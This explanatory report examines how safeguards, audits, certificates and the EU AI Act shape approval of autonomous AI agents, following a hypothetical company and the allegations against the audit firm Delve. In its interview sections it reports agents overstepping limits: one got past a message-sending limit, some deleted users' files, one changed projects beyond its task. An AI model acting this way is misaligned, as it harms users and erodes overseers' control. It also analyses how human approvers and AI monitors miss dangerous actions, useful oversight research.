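Databricks, which sells data and AI software that includes governance tools, promotes the claim that companies using such tools put far more AI projects into production. A large difference can appear even when the tools have no effect, so this would be strong evidence that safeguards win approval only if the tools cause the difference.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 100 large ones each have 24 AI projects in production and 900 small ones each have one. Governance tools have no effect on the number of projects, but 80% of the large companies and 10% of the small ones have bought them.

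| | Companies | Projects in production | Projects per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| With governance tools | 170 | 2,010 | 11.8 |
| Without | 830 | 1,290 | 1.6 |

Companies with the tools have nearly eight times as many projects as companies without them, but this could be purely because large companies do more of everything. Comparing companies of the same size would remove that problem. The projects could still have come before the tools, since a company can track two projects in a spreadsheet but may need software for 20.

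The claim could still be partly true. A shared tool can save each team from building its own access controls and give security reviewers something concrete to approve. A fair test would track companies before and after they bought the tool and compare them with similar companies that bought it a year later. Databricks has an obvious interest in the result, but it is also one of the few companies with the customer records to run such a test. Even a clear effect would not show whether approvers were responding to how well the tool worked or to the company having one.

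### What a stated condition can show

When leaders name a condition for approving an agent, they show which safeguards they think a responsible company should ask for. Their answers help researchers decide which safeguards to include in an experiment. The answers are weaker evidence of what leaders do, because naming a condition is easy, while insisting on it might delay a project by three months.

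If surveys asked about past decisions, leaders would find it harder to answer with what they intend instead of what they did. A survey could ask which agent last received wider access, which safeguards it had, who had tested them and when, and which request the leader last turned down. It could start with the 200 leaders Caylent surveyed, about 119 of whom said that their agents already ran autonomously on live systems. If most of the 119 could give the date and result of a recent test for each guardrail, there would be a much stronger case that companies are responding to better protection. If most could produce only a policy or a vendor's certificate, critics would have a better case than any current survey gives them.

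Even a hypothetical question could show whether leaders care how well a safeguard works. Researchers could ask half of them whether they would approve an agent whose changes the company can roll back. They could ask the other half the same question, but add that the rollback failed three times out of ten in the company's last drill. With 100 leaders in each half, the survey would probably detect a difference in approval rates of about 20 percentage points.

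## What interviews with software teams show

Interviewers can ask developers why they added one safeguard and skipped another, and what happened afterwards. But the studies are small and participants describe their own conduct, so the number who raised a point is weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere. Most participants build or use agents, and few have the job of deciding what other people's agents may do, as Larkfield's security engineer does.

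### Risks close to the product

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all building agents for end users. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product, then took one risk that their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls for each.

Developers prioritized risks that threatened the product. Fourteen worried about the agent doing its task badly, 13 about users rejecting it, 12 about failures in live use and 11 about breaking regulations. They paid less attention to more distant harms, such as job losses. This bias isn't always dangerous, since even a team that thought only about the product would want to stop Larkfield's agent from wiping a week of appointments, because the company would lose customers. But that team might care much less about a leak that no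 clinic would ever notice.

Many of the controls limited what made the agent useful. Fifteen developers restricted their agents to more predictable actions or answers, eight limited the tools available, and seven had a person confirm or revise what the agent did. One replaced an adaptable agent with a fixed workflow. Another complained that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent becomes. These safeguards directly reduced autonomy, although a team might never have released its agent without them.

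Developers also tended to rank a risk lower when they trusted the model, the tools or a verification step already in place. One worried less about an agent making up tool calls because the team had adopted an established method for guiding the agent's reasoning and newer, larger models rarely made that mistake. Another ranked data leaks higher because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Both rankings depended at least partly on how well the risk could be prevented, not just on whether a safeguard existed.

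But developers often had no good way to check whether their trust was justified. Ten struggled to assess agent risks, sometimes because they had too few realistic test cases. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls were themselves AI models. One developer, whose team used a disclaimer as a safeguard, called it "a crappy solution". Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on these risks, so other teams may be less careful.

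### Safeguards that slow the agent

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organizations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. All of them build agents for software engineering, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies.

Some teams avoided safeguards that might hold the agent back, even when they recognized the danger. "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed", one interviewee said, adding that they deal with problems when they occur. Serious problems included a live agent that got past a limit on sending messages, and agents that lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's files.

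Skipping a safeguard can be right when its burden outweighs the harm it would prevent, but the interviewee with closed eyes did not describe weighing the two. Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important limits outside the agent's instructions, through sandboxes, restricted access and human authorization. About 81% of their survey respondents rated this practice effective, though that figure reflects the opinions of people who build agents rather than a measured miss rate.

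Slow approval can have a similar result. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organizations, some of which still used review processes designed for six-month projects. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports AWS's finding that some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval. Any agents these teams build then go unreviewed, however strict the review process is. AWS benefits when companies adopt AI faster, but the problem is plausible.

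### Where agents strain older practices

Software teams already had ways to control what people and ordinary programs could do, and they now apply them to agents.

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access that its job requires. This is hard to apply to an agent, which chooses its steps as it goes and may need different access for its next task. Some of the IBM developers gave the agent the same data permissions as the person using it. That prevents a receptionist's agent from reading a manager's files. But if Larkfield's agent uses a senior developer's credentials, it can delete the live database even when its task is to change a font.

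Permissions that are safe individually can also be dangerous together. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that access control evaluates each request separately, so it can miss a series of permitted actions that together leak data. One IBM developer addressed part of this problem by forbidding the agent from ever using a confidential sales database together with a web search. An agent with 30 tools has 435 possible pairs to consider, and some leaks take more than two steps.

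Code review suffers because agents produce so much code. One of Lyu's interviewees said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines and are now 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up. At 400 lines an hour, 15,000 lines would take a reviewer almost a full working week.

Developers differ in how closely they review agents' work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. One read and approved every line because colleagues would later depend on someone knowing how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. Both choices make sense for the work involved, although prototypes are sometimes turned into products later.

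Careful code review is also a poor predictor of how closely someone checks an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. A manager at Larkfield who sees developers commenting thoroughly on code changes shouldn't assume that they also read the agent's database commands.

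A release gate is a condition that a change must meet before it goes live, usually a set of tests. Several developers in Dhanorkar's study relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. One thought that people could ignore the code entirely if they could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product needed. That is hard to guarantee, and 18 of Lyu's 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's work was good. Teams sometimes judged agents by old tests because they already had them, even when those tests were out of date and rejected good solutions.

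Agents are also difficult to test because the same agent can behave differently each time it runs. An agent that makes a dangerous mistake in one run out of ten will pass a single-run test nine times out of ten. Its behavior can also change when the provider updates the model, even though the company has changed nothing and has no new release to test.

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a sensitive step alone. At Larkfield, one developer might write a database change and another approve it. An agent with the first developer's credentials could write the change while that developer approved it as a supposed second reviewer. If the agent could also use the approver's credentials, it could write and approve the change itself. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for access that needs a challenge. The person first confirms that they meant the agent to have the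 access, then asks the team that owns the data to approve it. The paper also proposes industry standards for giving agents their own identities, so that anyone reading a log could tell the agent's actions from the developer's.

Some teams have a second AI model check the first one's work. Suppose each misses 20% of bad changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of bad changes get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20% still get through and the second model catches nothing extra. An IBM developer who worried about this called an AI-based control "another point of failure".

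Logged exceptions are recorded permissions to break a rule, ideally with a reason, a responsible person and an end date. GitLab's written risk acceptances are an example. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" also makes an exception, but usually gives no reason or end date. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so software should not treat them as a lasting preference. They interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and most of those who answered the permission questions wanted lasting records of what agents had done. Only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey logged or audited their agents' actions. Without such a log, Larkfield could not find out how often people had bypassed its rules.

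### Who answers for the agent

When several teams contribute to an agent, each may believe that another is responsible for the safeguards. Fifteen of the IBM developers described risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One said "I'm the tech guy" and left regulatory concerns to the organization. Another depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's team did not consider a priority. A developer in Dhanorkar's study used an agent that a different team had set up and had no say in which model it ran on.

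The IBM developers also disagreed about whom to blame when an agent fails. One saw the agent as just a tool and would blame the office worker using it. Another thought it wrong to fire an employee for something the agent did. Shared credentials make this harder to settle, because the employee's name appears in the log whether the employee or the agent acted.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks. Forty-five workers each rated the plausibility of ten scenarios from their own occupation, and the average score was 4.03 out of 5. In 17% of all the scenarios, people lost the ability or the habit of questioning what the agent produced. Nearly all the scenarios about fading skills and oversight involved an agent that assisted a worker rather than replacing them.

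These percentages describe what the model wrote, and La Malfa and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in real workplaces. The scenarios are more useful for suggesting what to look for there. For example, they consider that responsibility may become so widely spread that workers can no longer understand or challenge a decision. The security engineer at Larkfield might have accepted the agent because a developer would approve each database change, and the developer might then approve each change because the engineer had accepted the agent.

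### Whether safeguards or autonomy come first

If a safeguard works as a kind of permission, people should let an agent do more once it is in place, and many developers say they would. In Salerno's survey, 82% were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55% were more likely to when safeguards limited risky actions. Three interviewees paid less attention to requests when the agent worked in a controlled environment. One survey respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly.

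That is reasonable if the sandbox contains the damage. But one of the three interviewees also recalled giving an agent access to a whole workspace when only one project needed changing, and the agent changed other projects too. It had stayed within its permissions, which were broader than the task required. The survey questions didn't give miss rates for the safeguards, so the answers can't show whether respondents would have granted agents more permissions if the safeguards were better.

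Most respondents in the same survey also set limits that safeguards might not change. 56% said they would never give an agent administrator-level access to a machine, and 62% said they would never let one see sensitive data. People may be less strict in practice than in a questionnaire, but these answers suggest that having a safeguard is not always enough to win approval.

Wu's survey gives a stronger reason to doubt that safeguards lead developers to grant agents more autonomy. Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers reported giving agents in 11 kinds of work with which safeguards they used, and none of the 110 comparisons showed a significant link. With about 200 people and so many comparisons, the survey could have missed a modest link. Cautious developers may also use more safeguards and grant less autonomy, which could hide a real effect. Yet when developers were asked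 what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for safeguards, namely clear limits, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes.

Other developers gave the agent freedom first and restricted it after something went wrong. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes one who took away an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he hadn't intended. The teams in Lyu's study that dealt with problems as they occurred also put autonomy first. But another participant in *From Preventive to Reactive* wrote a file of rules for the agent before starting work, and felt more confident reviewing the output as a result.

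Problems with agents don't reliably make people more careful, though. In Wu's survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about someone else's accident may affect people much less than losing their own files.

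Some developers relaxed their supervision without any new safeguard. About a third of Salerno's respondents paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned to test the result and ship it if it worked. This developer stopped reading because of the deadline but also had a sandbox, so a researcher who didn't know about the deadline might attribute the change to the sandbox.

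AWS recommends that companies start with human approval, give an agent more autonomy only as it proves reliable, and keep the option of restricting it again, like "probation for a new hire". This is sensible if the trial resembles the job, but Larkfield's three-month trial on laptops did not.

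## How certificates and laws become conditions of approval

Larkfield can put an agent on probation, but it can't watch the vendor's engineers or inspect the vendor's servers, so it relies on documents for those. Some purchasing processes stop until the documents arrive. Whether a company uses an agent can therefore depend on an accountant's report or a certificate, even if that document contains almost nothing about the agent.

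### From a questionnaire to a purchase

Suppose Larkfield wants to buy a second agent, to answer clinics' support emails. Its security engineer sends the vendor a questionnaire to find out whether it has a current SOC 2 report. The vendor doesn't, and it has already lost two sales for lack of one, so it hires an accounting firm to audit it. Eight months later it sends Larkfield the report. The engineer attaches the report to the purchase request, and procurement marks that item complete. The support team may use the agent once the other items are complete too. This is compliance-driven adoption, in which an organization holds a purchase until it receives a required document.

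Vendors know that buyers work this way. The Cloud Security Alliance tells them that a SOC 2 report will help them "close deals faster". In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser writes that a vendor's clearest reason to seek that newer certificate would be that buyers ask for it.

Procurement's form looks the same whether the engineer read all 90 pages of the report or only the cover. A safeguard's existence could therefore come to matter more than its performance without anyone deciding that it should. There seem to be no published figures on how often buyers read these reports. A large buyer could get a rough idea from its own records by checking whether it turned down vendors more often when their reports listed failed controls.

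Larkfield is also a vendor, and its clinics send it their own questionnaires. If its coding agent starts deploying to live servers in September, the SOC 2 report the clinics have on file will cover the year before, when people made every deployment, but the clinics' forms will still show the SOC 2 item as complete.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC 2 in 2011 for cloud and technology companies, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. The AICPA writes the criteria, and a vendor hires a licensed accounting firm to check whether it meets them. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, so a vendor can leave out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system does its work completely, accurately and with authorization. Of the five, processing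 integrity comes closest to addressing whether an agent edits the right records.

The vendor's managers write a description of their system and assert that the description is fair and that their controls are suitably designed. The accountant then gives an opinion on the same points, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The opinion covers only the system as described, so if the vendor describes its hosting platform but leaves out its support agent, the accountant has formed no opinion about the agent.

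For a Type I report, an accountant evaluates the design of the controls on one date. Scrut's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* describes this as checking whether a control would address the risk if it operated as intended. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the tests and their results.

Suppose the vendor requires a second engineer to approve every code change. For a Type I report, the accountant would check that the rule makes sense and that the vendor has put it in place. For a Type II report, she might pick 25 changes from the year and check each for the approval. If one change in ten had skipped approval, she would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. If one in 50 had, her chance would be only 40%. All of this assumes that the accountant really did the tests. Accusations against the compliance startup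 Delve and warnings from accountants themselves have put that in doubt.

Even a perfect audit result would not show how often approvers miss bad changes, because the accountant checks for a record that someone approved the change and usually cannot tell whether that person would have noticed a bad one. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands. An auditor who checked only that a person had answered every prompt would have concluded that the control worked every time.

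Scrut also points out that "there is no such thing as a SOC 2 certificate". A certificate usually means that someone passed, but an accountant can issue a SOC 2 report with serious reservations, and even a report without them can list controls that failed some of the tests. KPMG notes that a report highlights where controls departed from their intended design. The buyer is supposed to read these parts and decide whether the controls are good enough for the intended use. A questionnaire that asks only whether a report exists leaves out this review.

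Reports also go out of date. KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* calls a Type I report "a snapshot in time" and says that a Type II report gives assurance for the audit period. If that period was 2025 and Larkfield's engineer reads the report in September 2026, its newest evidence is nine months old. The report would not cover a setting released in March 2026 that lets the agent send emails without approval.

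### What a clean report leaves out

In an August 2026 note, the Cloud Security Alliance objected that the SOC 2 criteria date from 2017 and include no common baseline for AI, and that companies find it hard to attribute an agent's actions to a person.

The date is the weakest of these objections. In 2022 the AICPA revised its guidance on applying the criteria, and in July 2025 it revised its rules for system descriptions. The criteria are also general enough to apply to agents, so a company that has to restrict who can change its database has to restrict agents as well as employees.

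The lack of a baseline matters more. One vendor could list a control requiring it to measure its action check's miss rate every month and delay any release where the rate exceeds 10%. The accountant would test whether the vendor had done this, and the report would be good evidence about the safeguard. Another vendor could list no controls on its agent and still receive a clean report, and Larkfield's questionnaire would record the same answer for both.

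When agents use their owners' credentials, the resulting attribution problem affects even the controls that a report covers. An accountant who compared the names in the database log with a list of authorized engineers would find nothing wrong, even if agents had made some of the changes without any engineer seeing them.

The Alliance promotes its own alternative, so it gains when buyers lose confidence in SOC 2. But buyers can check its claim about the missing baseline themselves by comparing the controls on agents listed in two vendors' SOC 2 reports.

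### Certificates written for AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to deal with AI risks. Unlike SOC 2, it leads to a certificate. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes the rules for certification bodies that audit these systems. The rules are meant to make these bodies competent and consistent.

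A certifier under ISO/IEC 42001 may ask how a vendor tests its agents, but doesn't have to attack one itself. A vendor could follow its own procedures, measure a miss rate of 40%, record that it accepts the risk, and keep its certificate. The certificate is still useful because a vendor with a working procedure for reviewing risks is more likely than one without to notice that its check has got worse. But Larkfield would be relying on the vendor's procedures, without a miss rate for the agent it was about to buy.

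AIUC-1 is closer to a test of the agent. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 and also offers insurance for agents. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls for risks such as prompt injection and unauthorized actions, with technical retests every quarter between yearly audits. The Cloud Security Alliance says a typical assessment takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's controls, then helps close them. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement that third parties test agents at least every three months for harmful answers and behavior outside their intended scope.

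The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get an insurance policy based on the certificate. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If none of 5,000 independent attacks succeeded, the true success rate for attacks of that kind would very probably be below 0.06%. That would be much better evidence than a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate normally offers. A buyer would still need to know how many of the simulated attacks succeeded, and whether they resembled the attacks her own agent will face.

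| Document | What the examiner looks at | Who examines it | Does anyone test the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | Controls that the vendor describes | An accounting firm that the vendor hires | Only if the vendor lists such a test among its controls |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the organization manages AI | A certification body | The certifier doesn't have to |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Controls on an agent that the vendor selects | AIUC, and an auditor that AIUC accredits | Yes, with retests every quarter |

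Zeltser has several reservations about AIUC-1. It doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. In some areas, such as safety and effects on society, documents alone can satisfy a requirement. The certificate reflects only the yearly audit, so a buyer must request the latest quarterly results. And AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, whose payments from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

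AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. The strength of this incentive depends on who pays the claims. Suppose a policy costs $50,000 a year and pays out $1 million if an agent causes a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 2%, the insurer expects to keep $30,000. If the chance is really 8%, it expects to lose $30,000, so it has good reason to want an honest test. A company that only sold the policy for a 15% commission would earn $7,500 in both cases, at least until the insurer ended the arrangement. Buyers who rely on the founders' argument therefore need to know whether AIUC itself would pay the claims.

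Insurance can also get an agent approved without making it safer. Larkfield's managers might accept a fairly unreliable support agent if an insurer would pay for its mistakes. This is reasonable if the policy covers everyone who gets hurt, but a patient who misses a cancer appointment may get nothing from a policy that pays Larkfield.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act makes some of this compulsory. Its strictest requirements apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk, either because they form part of a regulated product such as a medical device or because they serve a listed purpose. The listed purposes fall in areas that include education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Larkfield's coding agent probably falls outside all of them. But if Larkfield opened an office in Dublin and used an agent to rank job applicants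 there, that agent would be high-risk.

Companies do not have to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply to the listed purposes from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The date moved partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended deadline that August.

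The standards matter because of the presumption of conformity. If a vendor follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the vendor meets the matching legal requirements. CMS, another law firm, stresses that this is not automatic approval. Authorities can still ask questions and rebut the presumption, but the burden of proof shifts in the vendor's favor. This saves honest vendors from having to invent their own way of complying. But a weak standard would give the same presumption to vendors with weak safeguards, so it matters who writes the standards and how. The Ombudswoman asked the European Commission on November 27 to be more open about this process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

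So far, one standard for high-risk systems carries the presumption. Digital Policy Alert gives October 14, 2026 as the date it enters into force. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the standard covers an AI provider's quality management system. Europe has therefore started with how a vendor is run, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Standards bodies are still working on the rest, and standards on accuracy or human oversight could bring the law closer to measured performance.

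Before selling a high-risk system, a vendor must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, vendors assess their own systems for every listed purpose except biometrics, where some need an outside body. The vendor of Larkfield's hiring agent could therefore declare the agent compliant without anyone else testing it. The declaration would still be worth more than an ordinary sales claim, because authorities can check it.

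Larkfield would have duties too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The companies must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell workers before using the system on them, and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think following the instructions could create a serious risk, they must stop using the system and notify the authorities.

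These duties address Green's complaint that organizations appoint overseers who cannot do the job. But Larkfield would monitor its agent based on the vendor's instructions. If those instructions don't mention testing the reviewer with a deliberately bad recommendation, Larkfield could probably comply without ever running that test.

### Which changes require a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Changes that a system makes by continuing to learn aren't substantial if the vendor planned and assessed them in advance.

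Many ordinary updates are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through the case of a retailer that uses AI to screen job applicants. The table applies that reasoning to a hiring agent like Larkfield's.

| Change | Is a new assessment needed? |
|---|---|
| The company also uses the agent to choose staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis | Probably, unless the original assessment covered this |
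| The company uses it for every job opening instead of only entry-level ones | Unclear |
| The company lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the agent's settings | Unclear, although the risk can change without any new code |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one | Depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it |

If Larkfield itself made a substantial modification, the law would treat it as the provider of the modified system, and Larkfield would have to do the assessment. A company could unknowingly take on the vendor's legal duties by adding a feature to a product it bought.

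Vendors can reduce the number of new assessments by covering more anticipated changes in the original one. This could be good for safety if the vendor tests the agent with several models and settings before release, but less so if it only lists more changes.

Schnurr proposes that official guidelines treat changes to safeguards as changes that may affect compliance. These include new filters, replaced guardrails, different safety thresholds and changes to human oversight. A vendor that replaced its action check would then have to consider whether the agent needed a new assessment. This would be a form of re-verification, but only the changed parts would need new tests. The think tank that published his paper received support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, but the proposal would, if anything, give such companies more work.

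These rules are hard to apply to agents. If a company gives a general-purpose assistant to all its employees, there may be no original assessment to compare a change with. If the assistant then starts ranking applicants on its own while helping someone in HR, Schnurr finds it unclear who is responsible, since nobody chose to use it for that purpose. Chains of systems raise a similar problem. He describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterward. An update that makes the ratings more accurate could make the alarms worse, even though the alarm system hadn't changed and the update wasn't a substantial modification.

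Under the transition rules, a vendor that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new requirements apply can generally keep selling the same type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from rebuilding working products. But it could also lead a vendor to put off a redesign that would improve a safeguard, because the change would bring the whole system under the new requirements.

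### The case for the documents

Shared documents can save a lot of work. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers and each would need three days to examine how it protects their data. Together they would spend 3,000 days on nearly identical work, and the vendor's staff would have to answer the same questions 1,000 times. If one audit takes 100 days and each customer spends half a day reading the report, the total falls to 600 days. A company of Larkfield's size could never have sent someone to examine the vendor, so without a report it may have only the vendor's word to rely on.

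The saving is greatest where every customer depends on the same thing, such as the vendor's data center, and shrinks when customers use different settings. A report can't easily cover 1,000 different sets of permissions, so Larkfield would still have to test its own permissions.

Documents also make it easier to hold someone responsible. If managers state in a SOC 2 report that they review employees' access every quarter but never did, a customer can point to a specific false statement. The same applies inside a company. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organizational chart doesn't prove that anyone oversees an AI system. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what should make them step in, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A Larkfield manager who had to record those details for the database changes might discover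 that the reviewer had no power to stop the agent.

A deadline for a certificate or audit report can force a company to do work it had been putting off. A vendor that wants a clean Type II report has to operate its controls for months, and one that wants AIUC-1 has to fix the gaps AIUC finds. But the evidence that this improves safety is thin, because many of the people who describe these benefits sell audits, certificates or advice on getting them.

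AIUC's founders argue that the insurance industry gave rise to UL, which tested electrical appliances, and that car insurers developed crash tests (Fortune, 2025). "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing", said Kvist of AIUC. These are good precedents for outside testing, but both involved testing the product, not the manufacturer's management system. They therefore support AIUC-1's quarterly attacks on agents far better than they support a certificate for good procedures.

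Buyers could learn more from all of these documents by changing the questionnaire. Larkfield could ask what share of dangerous actions the agent's safeguards let through in the latest test, who ran the test, and which version they tested, rather than whether the vendor has a SOC 2 report. A vendor that already tests its safeguards could answer in a few minutes, and Larkfield's engineer could compare that share with the next vendor's.

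## What reviews of audits have found

Larkfield's engineer can ask a vendor better questions, but she still has to trust whoever checked the answers. Critics say that much of this checking is audit theater, also called audit washing, which gives the appearance of assurance without finding out whether the safeguards work. Readers can rarely tell from a report alone whether that is true of an audit, because they did not see the audit. In a few cases, reviewers have later examined the audits themselves.

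The phrase covers several very different failures. Suppose a vendor with a SOC 2 report supplies an agent that answers clinics' emails, and the agent sends one patient's records to another patient. Any of the following could have happened.

| Failure | What happened | How someone could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The accountant signed without testing anything | Compare the report with the evidence behind it, or with other clients' reports |
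| Narrow scope | The accountant tested the hosting platform properly and never looked at the agent | Read the description of what the audit covered |
| Weak standard | The accountant checked the agent as the standard requires, but the standard accepts any miss rate | Compare the standard's requirements with its purpose |
| Unread report | The report lists a failed control on the agent, but nobody at Larkfield opened it | Ask the approver what the report found |

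Stricter auditors would prevent the fraud, but they would not get anyone to read the report. A better standard does not help if the accountant never runs the tests.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits and similar checks. It reached a valuation of $300 million and says it has more than 1,700 customers. In March 2026, an anonymous employee of one customer, who had compared notes with people at other customers, accused the company of fraud in a post titled *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). The post alleged that Delve supplied fake evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and sent clients to audit firms that signed whatever they received. Delve denies this.

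Much of the case rests on a spreadsheet, leaked in December 2025, that linked to clients' draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and searched them for sentences from the section in which each company describes its own security. One sentence, about software that scans devices automatically, appeared in 493 reports. Another, which contains a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. These searches show that the reports shared sentences, but they don't establish that the reports were 99.8% identical.

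Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that such overlap is normal because many clients adopt the same standard set of controls and Delve uses templates that auditors provide. This reasonably explains similar descriptions and lists of controls. It explains similar test results less well, since those are supposed to depend on what the auditor found at each company.

DeepDelver's strongest evidence is in the test results. The files included 259 Type II reports, which list test results. According to DeepDelver, the auditor reported in all 259 that it could not test the deletion of departing customers' data because no customer had left. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 would do so is about 7%. If each had a 95% chance, it is about two in a million. All 259 reports also listed a control requiring insurance against cyberattacks,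 but the conclusion that followed did not address insurance and said only that there had been no cyber incidents to test.

DeepDelver says some drafts contained the auditor's verdict and test results before the client had described its systems. Delve responds that these were only drafts for clients to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. If so, the results in the drafts were placeholders, and the auditors should have replaced many of them. DeepDelver claims they didn't, and shows one company whose final report differed from the draft only by a digital signature. An outsider could test this claim by collecting 30 final reports from Delve's clients and comparing them with the leaked drafts.

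The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. According to DeepDelver, their company submitted ready-made minutes for a board meeting that never took place and still passed the audit. Delve calls such documents templates and says customers are responsible for reviewing and changing them. A template for minutes is harmless if a meeting follows. But if DeepDelver's account is right, the customer and the auditor were both at fault, whatever Delve intended.

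Another allegation concerns the public web pages where Delve's clients list their security measures. DeepDelver says that the page was already complete when the company first logged in, before it had done any work, and that it listed a penetration test and data recovery drills the company never carried out. DeepDelver compared 322 such pages and found the same 51 controls on 321 of them. *Response to Misleading Claims* does not address these pages.

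Delve later softened its position in some respects. *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, a statement from its chief executive, says that the company grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, halting automation that touched audits, and offering customers free re-audits. The statement also blames a "coordinated smear campaign" by an attacker who bought Delve's product under false pretenses and took its data. Even if that is true, it has little bearing on whether the reports were sound. Nobody seems to dispute that the leaked file is real, since the statement calls it Delve's "audit tracking spreadsheet".

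The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, quietly removed it from its directory. Delve described this as parting ways. No regulator or court seems to have ruled on the allegations. Based on the published evidence, the test results in the drafts probably came from a template. It is much less clear how much testing the auditors did before they signed.

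A worthless report also doesn't mean that the audited company is insecure. Scape, a Delve customer, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), the day after learning of the allegations, that its controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". That may well be true, but Scape's own customers would now have to take its word for it, which an audit is supposed to make unnecessary.

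DeepDelver's description of the purchase suggests why companies buy such reports. Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. DeepDelver now sees many warning signs, but says that the company "just wanted to get the job done quickly". Compliance took about four hours plus two for each employee, or 44 hours for a company of 20, while doing it properly later took more than 200 hours.

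### How the accountants responded

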